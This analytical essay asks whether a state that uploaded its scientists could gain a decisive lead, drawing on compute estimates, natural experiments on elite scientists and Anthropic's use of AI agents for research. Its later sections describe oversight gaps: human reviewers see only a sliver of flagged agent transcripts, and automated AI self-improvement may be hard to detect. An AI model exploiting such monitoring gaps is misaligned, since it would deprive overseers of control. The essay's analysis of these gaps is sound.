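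The main inputs agree with the survey. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of work by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1–3 petabytes of memory. For a mouse, the full survey gives about 10¹⁴ operations a second and the summary gives 50 to 100 times more, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out the synapses. The difference hardly affects the number of chips, which depends on memory, on which the two versions agree.

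The number of synapses is a bigger problem. The summary lists the human figure as still to be determined. The essay's figure of 170 trillion is about 2,000 synapses per neuron, whereas Schons's essay implies 3,000 to 6,000. If Schons is right, the central estimate rises from 20,000 chips to between 30,000 and 60,000.

### A speed-up of five

A brain simulation advances in steps, each covering 100 microseconds of the upload's life. Every chip must finish its share of a step before any chip can start the next, so at a speed-up of N, the machine has 100/N microseconds for each step.

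With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate what they do next. At five times human speed, each step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step can take only ten microseconds, so the chips can't finish the calculation in time. The essay concludes that uploads could run at up to about five times human speed.

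A state willing to spend more could run its copies somewhat faster. A speed-up of 10 allows about 10 microseconds per step. With 40,000 chips, the calculation would take about 6 of those, leaving about 4 for communication. But a speed-up of 100 allows only one microsecond per step, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and return, and extra chips don't make messages travel faster. A speed-up that large would need different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

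Even a speed-up of 5 is optimistic compared with what anyone has done. Fudan's simulation used about 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120 of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. It also had simpler neurons and far fewer synapses. Its chips were much weaker than H100s, but an upload at a speed-up of 5 would have to run 600 times faster than the simulation did.

Hanson expected the cost of an upload to rise in proportion to its speed. In this estimate, however, a speed-up of up to 5 adds almost nothing to the cost, because the state needs all the chips for their memory anyway. The state would therefore run every upload as fast as the network allowed. A one-year lead would then bring the gains calculated earlier for a speed-up of 5, but this hardware could not deliver those for a speed-up of 100.

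At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, an upload on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. At full speed, that comes to $8,000 per hour of thinking, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. This is too expensive for staffing an ordinary laboratory, but a government might pay it for a few people whose work it couldn't get from anyone else.

### Two hundred copies or four million

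A state with 4 million H100-equivalents would have about a tenth of the essay's assumed world total for the end of 2026. If it used all of them and each upload needed 20,000 chips, it could run 200 uploads. These would cost about $70 billion a year at rental prices, which a large state could afford.

Now suppose a brain needs far less computing than this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match what a human brain can do. An H100 can reach roughly that rate on the matrix arithmetic for which it was designed, so one chip per upload would suffice and the state could run 4 million. The range in between is huge:

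| Assumption | Chips per upload | Uploads on 4 million chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation, all synapses kept | 40,000 | 100 | $80,000 |
| Central estimate, weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | 200 | $40,000 |
| Most synapses deleted | 10,000 | 400 | $20,000 |
| One byte of memory per synapse | 2,100 | 1,900 | $4,200 |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, without matrix arithmetic | 15 | 270,000 | $30 |
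| 10¹⁵ operations a second, with matrix arithmetic | 1 | 4 million | $2 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 20,000 because the higher one is for imitating the biology of a brain, while the lower one is for doing the brain's work by any method. Even after the savings, imitating the biology takes about 600 times as many operations. Brain wiring is also too irregular for fast matrix arithmetic, so the chips run those operations less efficiently, which adds another factor of about eight. The remaining factor of four comes from holding all the synapses in memory.

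The 4 million copies probably shouldn't count as uploads. One H100 can store only about one bit in memory for every 270 synapses in a human brain. If a scientist's knowledge depends on the strengths of her individual synapses, an upload of her won't fit on one chip unless someone finds an extraordinary way to compress it. A mind that did fit might be as clever as she is without being a copy of her, in which case the state would have built an AI.

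One possible way to get from 200 towards 4 million is to train an artificial neural network to imitate the upload. The essay's author guesses that imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour would be fairly cheap, but is much less confident about imitating how their thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years, which research depends on.

At a speed-up of 5, the first 200 uploads would do 1,000 years of thinking in a calendar year. If they were only as productive as ordinary researchers, a world with 10 million researchers would match their year's work in under an hour. Running rested copies around the clock might quadruple the uploads' output, but the world would still match it in under four hours. So the state would not gain a decisive advantage on the day it switched them on, unless each scientist it copied was as productive as many thousands of ordinary ones.

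The first uploads could matter much more if they reduced the computing power each upload needs, as Shulman expects. Getting from 20,000 chips per upload to one would take about 14 doublings of efficiency. Hanson thinks a thousandfold gain might come easily, and even that would let the same data centres run 200,000 uploads instead of 200. At the same speed, these would do a million years of thinking a year, a tenth as much as 10 million human researchers. On this estimate, the argument depends far more on the software gains than on the first uploads themselves.

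### Which technology arrives last

Bostrom expected computers to be plentiful if scanning or modelling was the last obstacle. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate which technology would come last. His program randomly draws the level of detail an emulation might need, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. It also draws dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience, and the first emulation arrives when the last of the three technologies is ready.

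In a model of brain emulation run through 100,000 scenarios, computing was the last technology to be ready in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If emulation ever arrives, the model puts the chance that it does so by 2053 at 25%, by 2064 at 50% and by 2080 at 75%. In a fifth of the scenarios, computers never become good enough for emulation.

Sandberg warns that these shares depend heavily on the model, and that much of the model is his own guesswork. When he used an older set of data on computer prices, neuroscience was the last obstacle in 51% of cases and computing in only 32%. The growth of AI data centres since 2014 also makes computing less likely to be the last obstacle. If Zanichelli and colleagues are right about the level of detail needed, the largest data centres could already hold an emulated human brain, but no one has the scan or knows how to turn it into a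 working person. Computing would be the last obstacle only if an emulation needed far more detail, such as individual molecules.

A long wait for neuroscience makes the eventual advantage more abrupt. Suppose the missing knowledge takes another 24 years and computing per dollar doubles every three. The money that would have run 200 uploads would then run about 51,000 on the first day. Sandberg measures this abruptness by how many emulations $1 million could run when the technology arrives. When computing comes last, $1 million runs one at most. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the number can be enormous. It reaches several billion in the top quarter of his scenarios, though he isn't sure how seriously to take them.

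Rivals would have the least warning in the case where a state gains the most copies at once, which is when neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. Sandberg notes that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after a long period when outsiders thought the field had stalled. If computing comes last instead, the world will see emulated mice and perhaps monkeys long before anyone can afford to emulate a human.

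### What rivals would see

The scan would be the hardest part to hide. The essay estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take 1,000 to 2,000 people to process the tissue and about 16,000 microscopes, when the world makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. A state could instead use 1,600 microscopes for ten years, which would be much easier to disguise as ordinary medical research but would give rivals ten years to catch up.

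Staffing might reveal the project sooner than equipment would. In a field of fewer than 500 specialists, people would notice if everyone in one country stopped publishing. The state would also have to practise on animals first, and its own scientists would probably want to publish their results if they emulated a mouse.

The computing would attract less attention. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 20,000 would use 14 megawatts before cooling, a small load for a data centre. Four million would use 2.8 gigawatts, which nobody could hide. But the buildings would look like other AI data centres, and satellite pictures can't show which program a chip is running. Rivals could probably tell that a state was trying to upload people, but might not know when it succeeded.

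The essay estimates that building an upload with the help of superhuman AI would take about six months if everything goes right and more than a year if it doesn't. Chemical preparation takes weeks, neurons in dishes need one to three months to mature, and a careful team would test the process on mice. A rival that started only after finding out would face the same delays, even with plenty of chips, so the first state could expect a lead of about a year unless somebody stole its work. By then, AI systems might be doing the same research more cheaply.

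### Whom the state could scan

A sensible government would first try destructive scanning on volunteers who were already dying, and would risk its most valuable scientists only after an earlier upload had done months of good work. The scan destroys the brain, so it could not be repeated if it missed a type of molecule that turned out to matter or damaged part of the tissue. The state would lose the scientist and get no working upload. Testing earlier uploads first would use up some of the state's lead.

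A government that plans ahead could get around the problem by preserving the brains of eminent scientists soon after they die, decades before it knew how to run them. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that technicians can take as long as they like to image chemically preserved tissue. The state would not have to ask anyone to give up their life, but it would still need consent from the scientists or their families. It also could not check the uploads against the living originals unless it had recorded their brain activity beforehand. Scans like Stanford's might be useful for that.

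The state wouldn't need many recruits, as Bostrom also suggested. If it could run only 200 uploads, ten scientists would be enough to fill that capacity with 20 copies of each. Uploading an eleventh would add a different scientist, but it would require another 1.2 million blocks of tissue and wouldn't increase the number of uploads the state could run.

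## What studies of elite scientists show about adding more of them

A state whose computers could run only 200 uploads would need each one to be worth thousands of ordinary researchers. Nobody has copied a scientist, but dictators, migrations and early deaths have suddenly changed how many top scientists a country or field has. Because these changes had little to do with how well the research was going, economists treat them as natural experiments and compare the affected fields with similar unaffected ones. None of these economists wrote about uploads, so any conclusion about copied scientists drawn from their results is an inference they have neither tested nor endorsed.

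### How much more the best scientists produce

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) traced the careers of 29,392 mathematicians who worked mainly in the United States before 1990. Among those who published anything between 1978 and 2008, the most common number of papers was one and the most common number of citations was zero. The most cited mathematician's papers from 1978 to 1991 received 20,274 citations, compared with an average of 110 and a median of 20.

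The average is the right comparison because a workforce's total output is its average output times its size. The most-cited mathematician in the sample had about 184 times as many citations as the average one. The 200 uploads would do 1,000 years of thinking in a calendar year. If each matched that mathematician, their work would equal 184,000 researcher-years, which 10 million ordinary researchers complete in about a week. If using rested copies quadrupled the uploads' output, the ordinary researchers would need about four weeks to match it.

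This is far too little to exceed the output of world science, but a state wouldn't spread its uploads over all of science. Suppose only 5,000 people in the world work on a military problem, such as tracking submarines. If the problem needed only thought, 184,000 researcher-years would equal almost 37 years of their work. So even the first few hundred uploads might matter a lot in one narrow field.

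The factor of 184, which is based on citations, is probably too high. The most prolific mathematician of the same period wrote about 35 times as many papers as the average. Borjas and Doran also had to give every co-author full credit for a joint paper, which inflates the totals of people with many collaborators. Nobody knows whether a paper with a thousand citations is worth a thousand times as much as a paper with one.

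### Ability, position and luck

An upload would keep a scientist's memories and skills but lose her laboratory, grants, students and most of her contacts. If her success came mainly from what was lost, her copies would achieve less than her record suggests.

The Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1990 are useful evidence because they changed country and employer mid-career. Borjas and Doran identified 336 who settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 they published 27 papers each on average, compared with 7 for the Americans, and received four times as many citations. Before they left, they had already published about twice as much as the colleagues who stayed behind. They seem to have kept whatever made them productive when they moved, and an upload would presumably keep it too. But American universities had picked people with strong records, and the study counts as émigrés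 only those who kept publishing after 1992, so it leaves out anyone whose career collapsed on arrival.

Eminent medical researchers often have very large grants, which makes it hard to tell how much of their output is due to the money. This is less of a worry for uploads, because a government that had paid for one would surely fund its work too.

Luck is a bigger problem, since a state that picks the most successful scientist in a large field will tend to pick someone who was lucky as well as able. Suppose ability made the leading mathematician 14 times as productive as the average and luck multiplied that by nearly 14 again. Her copies would inherit her ability but not her luck, so the uploads would add about half a day of world research instead of a week. Nobody can yet separate the two effects, because each scientist has only one career. The first state to run twenty copies of one person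 on comparable problems could do so by measuring how much their results differed.

### Losing people and losing buildings

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered German universities to dismiss their Jewish scientists, along with a few others whose politics it distrusted, and it later did the same in Austria. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports that 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria had lost their posts by 1941. The government chose whom to dismiss mostly by ancestry and not by the quality of their work, so researchers can use the dismissals to study what scientists contribute.

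*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a median department to about the 42nd percentile on a bell curve. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The dismissals were still reducing output after the effect of the bombing had faded. Moser and colleagues report that in Waldinger's earlier work the lasting decline came from weaker hiring afterwards.

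This favours copying, since good scientists were harder to replace than good buildings and an upload could replace them at once. It is less encouraging for a state that wants to do modern experimental science, because particle physicists today need far more equipment than the glassware with which a chemist of the 1930s could do important work. Waldinger also measured the effect of losing a tenth of a department's equipment, whereas a state that doubled its scientists overnight would halve the equipment available to each.

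*Peer Effects in Science* also used the dismissals, to test whether the scientists who stayed behind did worse after losing good colleagues. It found that professors did just as well after their own department got worse, but that their output depended strongly on having good co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. Doctoral students did depend on the quality of their department. An established scientist could therefore probably work well as an upload in a sealed building, provided the state also uploaded her main collaborators or let her talk to them. Training new scientists there would be harder.

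Scientists' deaths give a rough estimate of how much they contributed to their collaborators' output. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the co-authors of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. The losses depended much more on how close their ideas were to the star's than on whether they had worked nearby. For a star with 20 co-authors, the total loss would equal the output of 1 to 1.6 co-authors.

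If a star scientist's arrival helps a team about as much as a star's death hurts it, adding an uploaded star to a living team would make the team slightly better, and most of the upload's value would have to come from its own research. But the two effects might not be symmetrical, because a death interrupts projects already under way, and the decline that follows doesn't measure what the star had contributed to the field over the previous thirty years.

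### Why the émigré chemists helped American industry

Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 found work in the United States. Moser and colleagues asked whether American inventors patented more as a result. They examined 166 technology classes in which German or Austrian chemists had patented. Émigrés held patents in 60 of these classes. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% more in those 60 classes than in the other 106.

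The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow quickly in America. To deal with this, the economists used the fields all the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, wherever they later fled, since nobody could have chosen those fields with American prospects in mind. The estimate rose to 71%. One reason may be that prejudice kept the émigrés out of the best positions. The chemical firm Du Pont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates fall most when the economists account for each class's earlier trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

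For a state with uploads, how patenting grew matters more than the percentage. The growth came from inventors new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. American inventors already in the fields did not become more productive, and only 13 of the émigrés patented anything in America, with a total of 157 patents over half a century. The émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s.

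A secret laboratory would lose most of this benefit, because newcomers can't follow scientists whose existence they don't know about. An open programme could attract them, but then foreign chemists could read its patents too. The benefit would also come too late for a state with a one-year lead if living scientists had to learn from its uploads, since the co-inventors' main burst of work came seven years after the dismissals. Even if the newcomers were uploads themselves, running at five times human speed, seven years of learning would take them about a year and a half, which is still longer than the lead.

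Patents also don't capture the weapons research that a rival would fear most. Moser and colleagues left out the émigré physicists, such as Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe, because much of their work on the atomic bomb was secret and hardly any of it led to patents. A few brilliant people may matter more in a weapons project than in the chemical industry, but we can't tell from this study.

### Why the Soviet mathematicians crowded others out

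The Soviet mathematicians had a much less welcome effect on their American colleagues. Soviet mathematics had developed in isolation since the 1920s and focused more on fields such as differential and integral equations, while Americans did far more statistics. When the borders opened, some American mathematicians suddenly faced brilliant competitors in their own specialities, while others were hardly affected.

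Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier papers matched the Soviet pattern. By their estimate, a mathematician whose interests matched it perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose interests were unrelated to it. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American mathematician published in that time. The Americans most exposed to the émigrés also became less likely to write a major paper and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so America's total output of mathematics did not grow much.

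The United States added hundreds of first-rate mathematicians and got little extra research, but this may be weak evidence against copying scientists. Borjas and Doran attribute the crowding to a scarcity of jobs, journal space and attention. American universities had a roughly fixed number of posts, and unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. The chemists arrived in a field where companies could open new laboratories, which may be why they attracted people instead of displacing them.

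A state could add an upload without dismissing a living mathematician, but it would run short of chips and instruments. And if 200 geniuses all reported to the same few officials, many good results would go unread, as many good papers do, because people have only so much time to read.

### What happens to a field when its star dies

More copies of a dominant scientist could also discourage other people's ideas. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used the US National Library of Medicine's software to find papers on the same topics as each scientist's recent work, and treated each cluster of papers as a small field. They compared these fields with those of similar scientists who had lived.

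After a star scientist's death, her collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with her published about 9% more. That increase was largest among the most highly cited papers and came mostly from outsiders who had done little or no work in the field while she was alive. They worked on its central problems, but they built on newer research from elsewhere and seldom cited her.

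Few of the stars had the formal power to keep anyone out. Only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that award US government health grants in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. The effect appeared mainly in the fields of the most accomplished stars. A government couldn't solve this by keeping its uploads off committees, because young researchers inside the project might still defer to a famous physicist, especially if twenty copies of her agreed.

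Azoulay and colleagues note that the outsiders' total output did not rise after a star died, because they moved over from other work, and that many of the stars had been losing momentum just before they died. The findings may not apply outside the life sciences, in fields with tiny teams, such as pure mathematics, or enormous ones, such as particle physics. The outsiders' new papers took years to build up, so deference to uploads would do little harm over a one-year lead, but a state that relied on the same undying scientists for decades would have reason to worry about it.

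### Two hundred copies of one scientist

None of these studies tested the effect of adding a copy of a scientist. The émigrés brought knowledge that their new colleagues lacked. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and a copy of him would have been stuck too. He had asked everyone in America who might help before a visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, turned out to know a whole body of work on such questions.

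Duplicating a scientist is a drawback mainly when nobody knows how to solve the problem, because the copies will tend to find the same approaches promising and the same ones silly. When everyone knows what needs doing, copies can each take a different part of a design, or different cases of a long proof, and their similarity even helps them fit the parts together.

A simple model shows how quickly this limits them. Suppose any given scientist has a 20% chance of having the right background and way of thinking for some problem. If she has it, each copy of her that tries has a 25% chance of success, and if she lacks it every copy fails. With *m* different scientists and *c* copies of each, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

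1 − [1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.75ᶜ)]ᵐ.

The figures are invented, and the model assumes that different scientists' chances are independent. For 200 uploads it gives:

| Team | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 1 scientist, 200 copies | 20% |
| 2 scientists, 100 copies of each | 36% |
| 10 scientists, 20 copies of each | 89% |
| 20 scientists, 10 copies of each | 98% |
| 200 different scientists | almost 100% |

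Copies of one person never get past 20%, however many there are. Ten different scientists capture most of the available gain, which supports the earlier guess that a state with 200 uploads wouldn't need many recruits. These results don't support Bostrom's suggestion that one scanned brain might be nearly enough, at least for hard, open-ended research.

Copies would also be poor at catching each other's mistakes. If the errors of any two referees have a correlation of *r*, averaging the judgements of *n* referees is as informative as averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty copies would be about as informative as two independent referees.

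Bostrom's idea depends on retraining the copies in different fields, and the history of mathematics gives some reason to think this could work. Soviet and American mathematicians had the same kind of brains and worked on much the same subject, but after decades of separate teaching they were good at different things. A state could keep groups of copies apart, give them different books and problems, and bring them together later. Some people also seem better suited to retraining than others. The typical Soviet émigré to the United States had published in five or six fields of mathematics, compared with two for the typical American, and a state would be wise to look for similar range when choosing whom to scan.

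Retraining takes time even for a fast upload. At a speed-up of 5, a one-year lead allows five years of study, about enough for a doctorate in a new subject, but a copy that spends the year studying does no research until the lead is over. Soviet mathematics developed apart from the West for about 70 years, and the same upload would need 14 calendar years to experience that much time. A retrained copy would also keep the original's temperament and taste in problems, and nobody knows how much of a scientist's originality comes from those. Scanning a different person would add variety faster, but the scan alone would take about a year, so the state would have to choose its mix of scientists before its lead began.

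## What AI systems doing research show about copied researchers

AI systems are the only researchers that anyone has copied so far. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. An agent is an AI program that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. Much of this work goes into building better versions of Claude, so it is the closest thing yet to Shulman's uploads that improve uploads.

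The agents are far cheaper than uploads would be. The online essay that estimated 20,000 chips per upload assumes 8 to 16 per copy of a leading AI model. At $2 per chip per hour, a copy costs $16 to $32 an hour and an upload would cost $40,000. A state with enough chips for 200 uploads could instead run 250,000 to 500,000 copies of the model. Future models will probably be larger, but even at 100 chips each, the state could run 40,000 of them.

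Claude isn't a copy of any particular scientist, and its skills are uneven. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the same month, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on an outside review of the company. The reviewers had concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a new model.

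### The country of geniuses

Since 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel prizewinners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is Shulman's scenario with AI models in place of uploads, and Amodei similarly worries about which country will build this first.

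In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, quotes his condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He wants that lead to be as large as possible. In a second part, published on 30 November, he wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor without human help but might be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Anthropic already waits 14 days.

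Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) objects that Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard is right, and Shulman's argument about uploads has the same weakness. But Amodei's company has already tried adding copies, so there is some evidence on the earlier steps in the argument.

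### What tens of thousands of copies added

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July, had Claude investigate how people and AI had done them, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated each kind of task was. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely on its own. Claude led a task if it did most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised.

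The company produced these figures itself, with its own model as the judge. They measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had argued in March that existing data, mostly from benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. They proposed other measures, such as capital's share of research spending.

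The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

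Anthropic had also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive. The measures differ enormously:

| What increased at Anthropic | By how much | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' productivity, by their own estimate | about 12 times | Anthropic staff |
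| Code merged per contributor per day | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Pace of benchmark gains | 1.9 times | METR |
| Pace of benchmark gains, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | METR |

The formula for waiting time shows how researchers could be 12 times as productive at some of their work while the models improve only twice as fast. If researchers did 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the whole process would go twice as fast. The gap may also arise because researchers overrate the help they get, or because the remaining problems are harder than the old ones.

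METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, all of Anthropic's AI help adds about four-fifths of the progress the company used to make in a year. That is a large gain for one company, but far below the 40-fold increase that would put a rival four generations of weapons behind in a year.

### How solid the doubling is

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. The company has had trouble deciding whether it has reached this threshold. In a document published in August, it said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks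 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

In September, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its safety document for its model Opus 5.5 (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold, but it based this on models it expected to build rather than on those it had observed (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. So nobody has yet shown that copied researchers can keep a laboratory at double its old pace.

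The acceleration may also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One invention can therefore speed up a field without extra researchers. METR accepts that something other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. 80,000 Hours adds that a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

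Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives two further reasons why METR's benchmark figure could be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle whether the figure is too high, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster.

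### What slows the copies down

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude produced code faster than Anthropic's staff could check it, which made human review the first obvious bottleneck. People also see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only about 50 reach a human. Officials supervising uploads would have the same difficulty, unless they let uploads check one another.

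METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, though thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's finding is compatible with a bottleneck that slows a laboratory without stopping it. Anthropic could also let Claude review more of the code, but it would then know less about what it was building.

AI research suits copied researchers unusually well because nearly every step happens on a computer. Other sciences are less suitable, and researchers' use of Claude gives some idea of the difference. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* describes Anthropic's analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. Researchers spend 28.6% of their working time collecting data, but only 11.5% of their ordinary Claude sessions were about that, while about two-thirds were about data analysis and writing. People who study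 AI are 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions with Claude's coding tool.

If AI did everything except data collection instantly, and data collection took as long as it does now, research would go 3.5 times faster overall. Uploaded scientists would face nearly the same limit.

Scientists also seldom ask Claude for ideas. Thinking up research questions and hypotheses takes 7.1% of their time but made up 4.2% of the ordinary sessions and 2.1% of those with the coding tool. They may enjoy that part of the job and want to keep it. But it is the part where an exceptional scientist's judgement should matter most, and the record of AI agents provides little evidence about copying that judgement.

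### How long leads in AI last

AI developers already compete under conditions a little like an upload race, and the leaders have not got far ahead. Amodei wrote in November that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He called a six-week delay in training the next model at his own company, Anthropic, "very substantial". While Anthropic's pace was doubling, Google released four new models in about five weeks and claimed that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

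ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six or seven months behind American AI. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work so closely. According to the article, these companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and buy the same specialised training data more cheaply. Some also benefit from smuggled chips, stolen secrets and gossip at San Francisco parties.

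If the leader now makes two years of ordinary progress in each calendar year, a lag of six or seven months leaves the follower a little over one year of ordinary progress behind, and a lag of 13 or 14 months leaves it a little over two years behind. Kokotajlo thought a lead of this length could be decisive if technology moved 10 to 100 times faster than usual. AI companies have leads that long, but they are improving their models only about twice as fast as usual, and the rest of technology has not sped up to match.

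### What a gap between published models leaves out

Measured lags mostly compare released models, but the strongest models may still be unreleased. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that 80,000 Hours describes as better than any the public had seen. According to thezvi, Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when these models are included, and the released models alone could look like steady progress. A secret project's lead could therefore be longer than public comparisons suggest.

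A state that kept its uploads secret would also give its rivals much less to copy than Anthropic does, since Anthropic has to sell access to Claude and every customer can study its output. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap between leader and followers about doubles when followers can't learn from the leader, which is a rough guide to the effect of secrecy. The effect may be larger for uploads, because Chinese AI companies already know roughly what they are trying to build and have the staff and many of the chips, while a state surprised by a rival's uploads might first have to buy the microscopes needed to scan brains.

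Outsiders would find it hard to tell how much the uploads were achieving. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, its unpublished test scores and about fifteen interviews with staff, but still couldn't say whether the pace of research had risen by a third or tripled. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A foreign intelligence service watching a closed government laboratory would know even less, so rivals might badly underestimate a real lead or panic about one that didn't exist.

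### Whether AI makes an upload monopoly worthless

AI that can do most research will very probably exist before uploads do. The online essay predicts that AI will match people at nearly all mental work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades. AI might bring uploads forward by solving the remaining problems in neuroscience, but a state would then need excellent AI before it could have uploads. If current lags hold, its rivals would have similar AI within about a year, which is roughly how long the essay expects the uploads to take.

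With a tenth as many chips as the state uses for its 200 uploads, one of those rivals could run 25,000 to 50,000 AI agents. If the agents could do whatever the uploaded scientists did, the state's monopoly on uploads would give it almost no advantage. The essay argues that this is likely, because AI is improving quickly and is unlikely to stall at just the level needed to build emulations.

I would put less weight on that argument if AI stayed much better at some research skills than others. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely, since it sees no flattening so far, but a stall in one kind of skill is easier to imagine than a stall in all of them. If AI remained excellent at code and calculation but poor at choosing what to work on, uploads could do the part of research that still required people, faster than people could.

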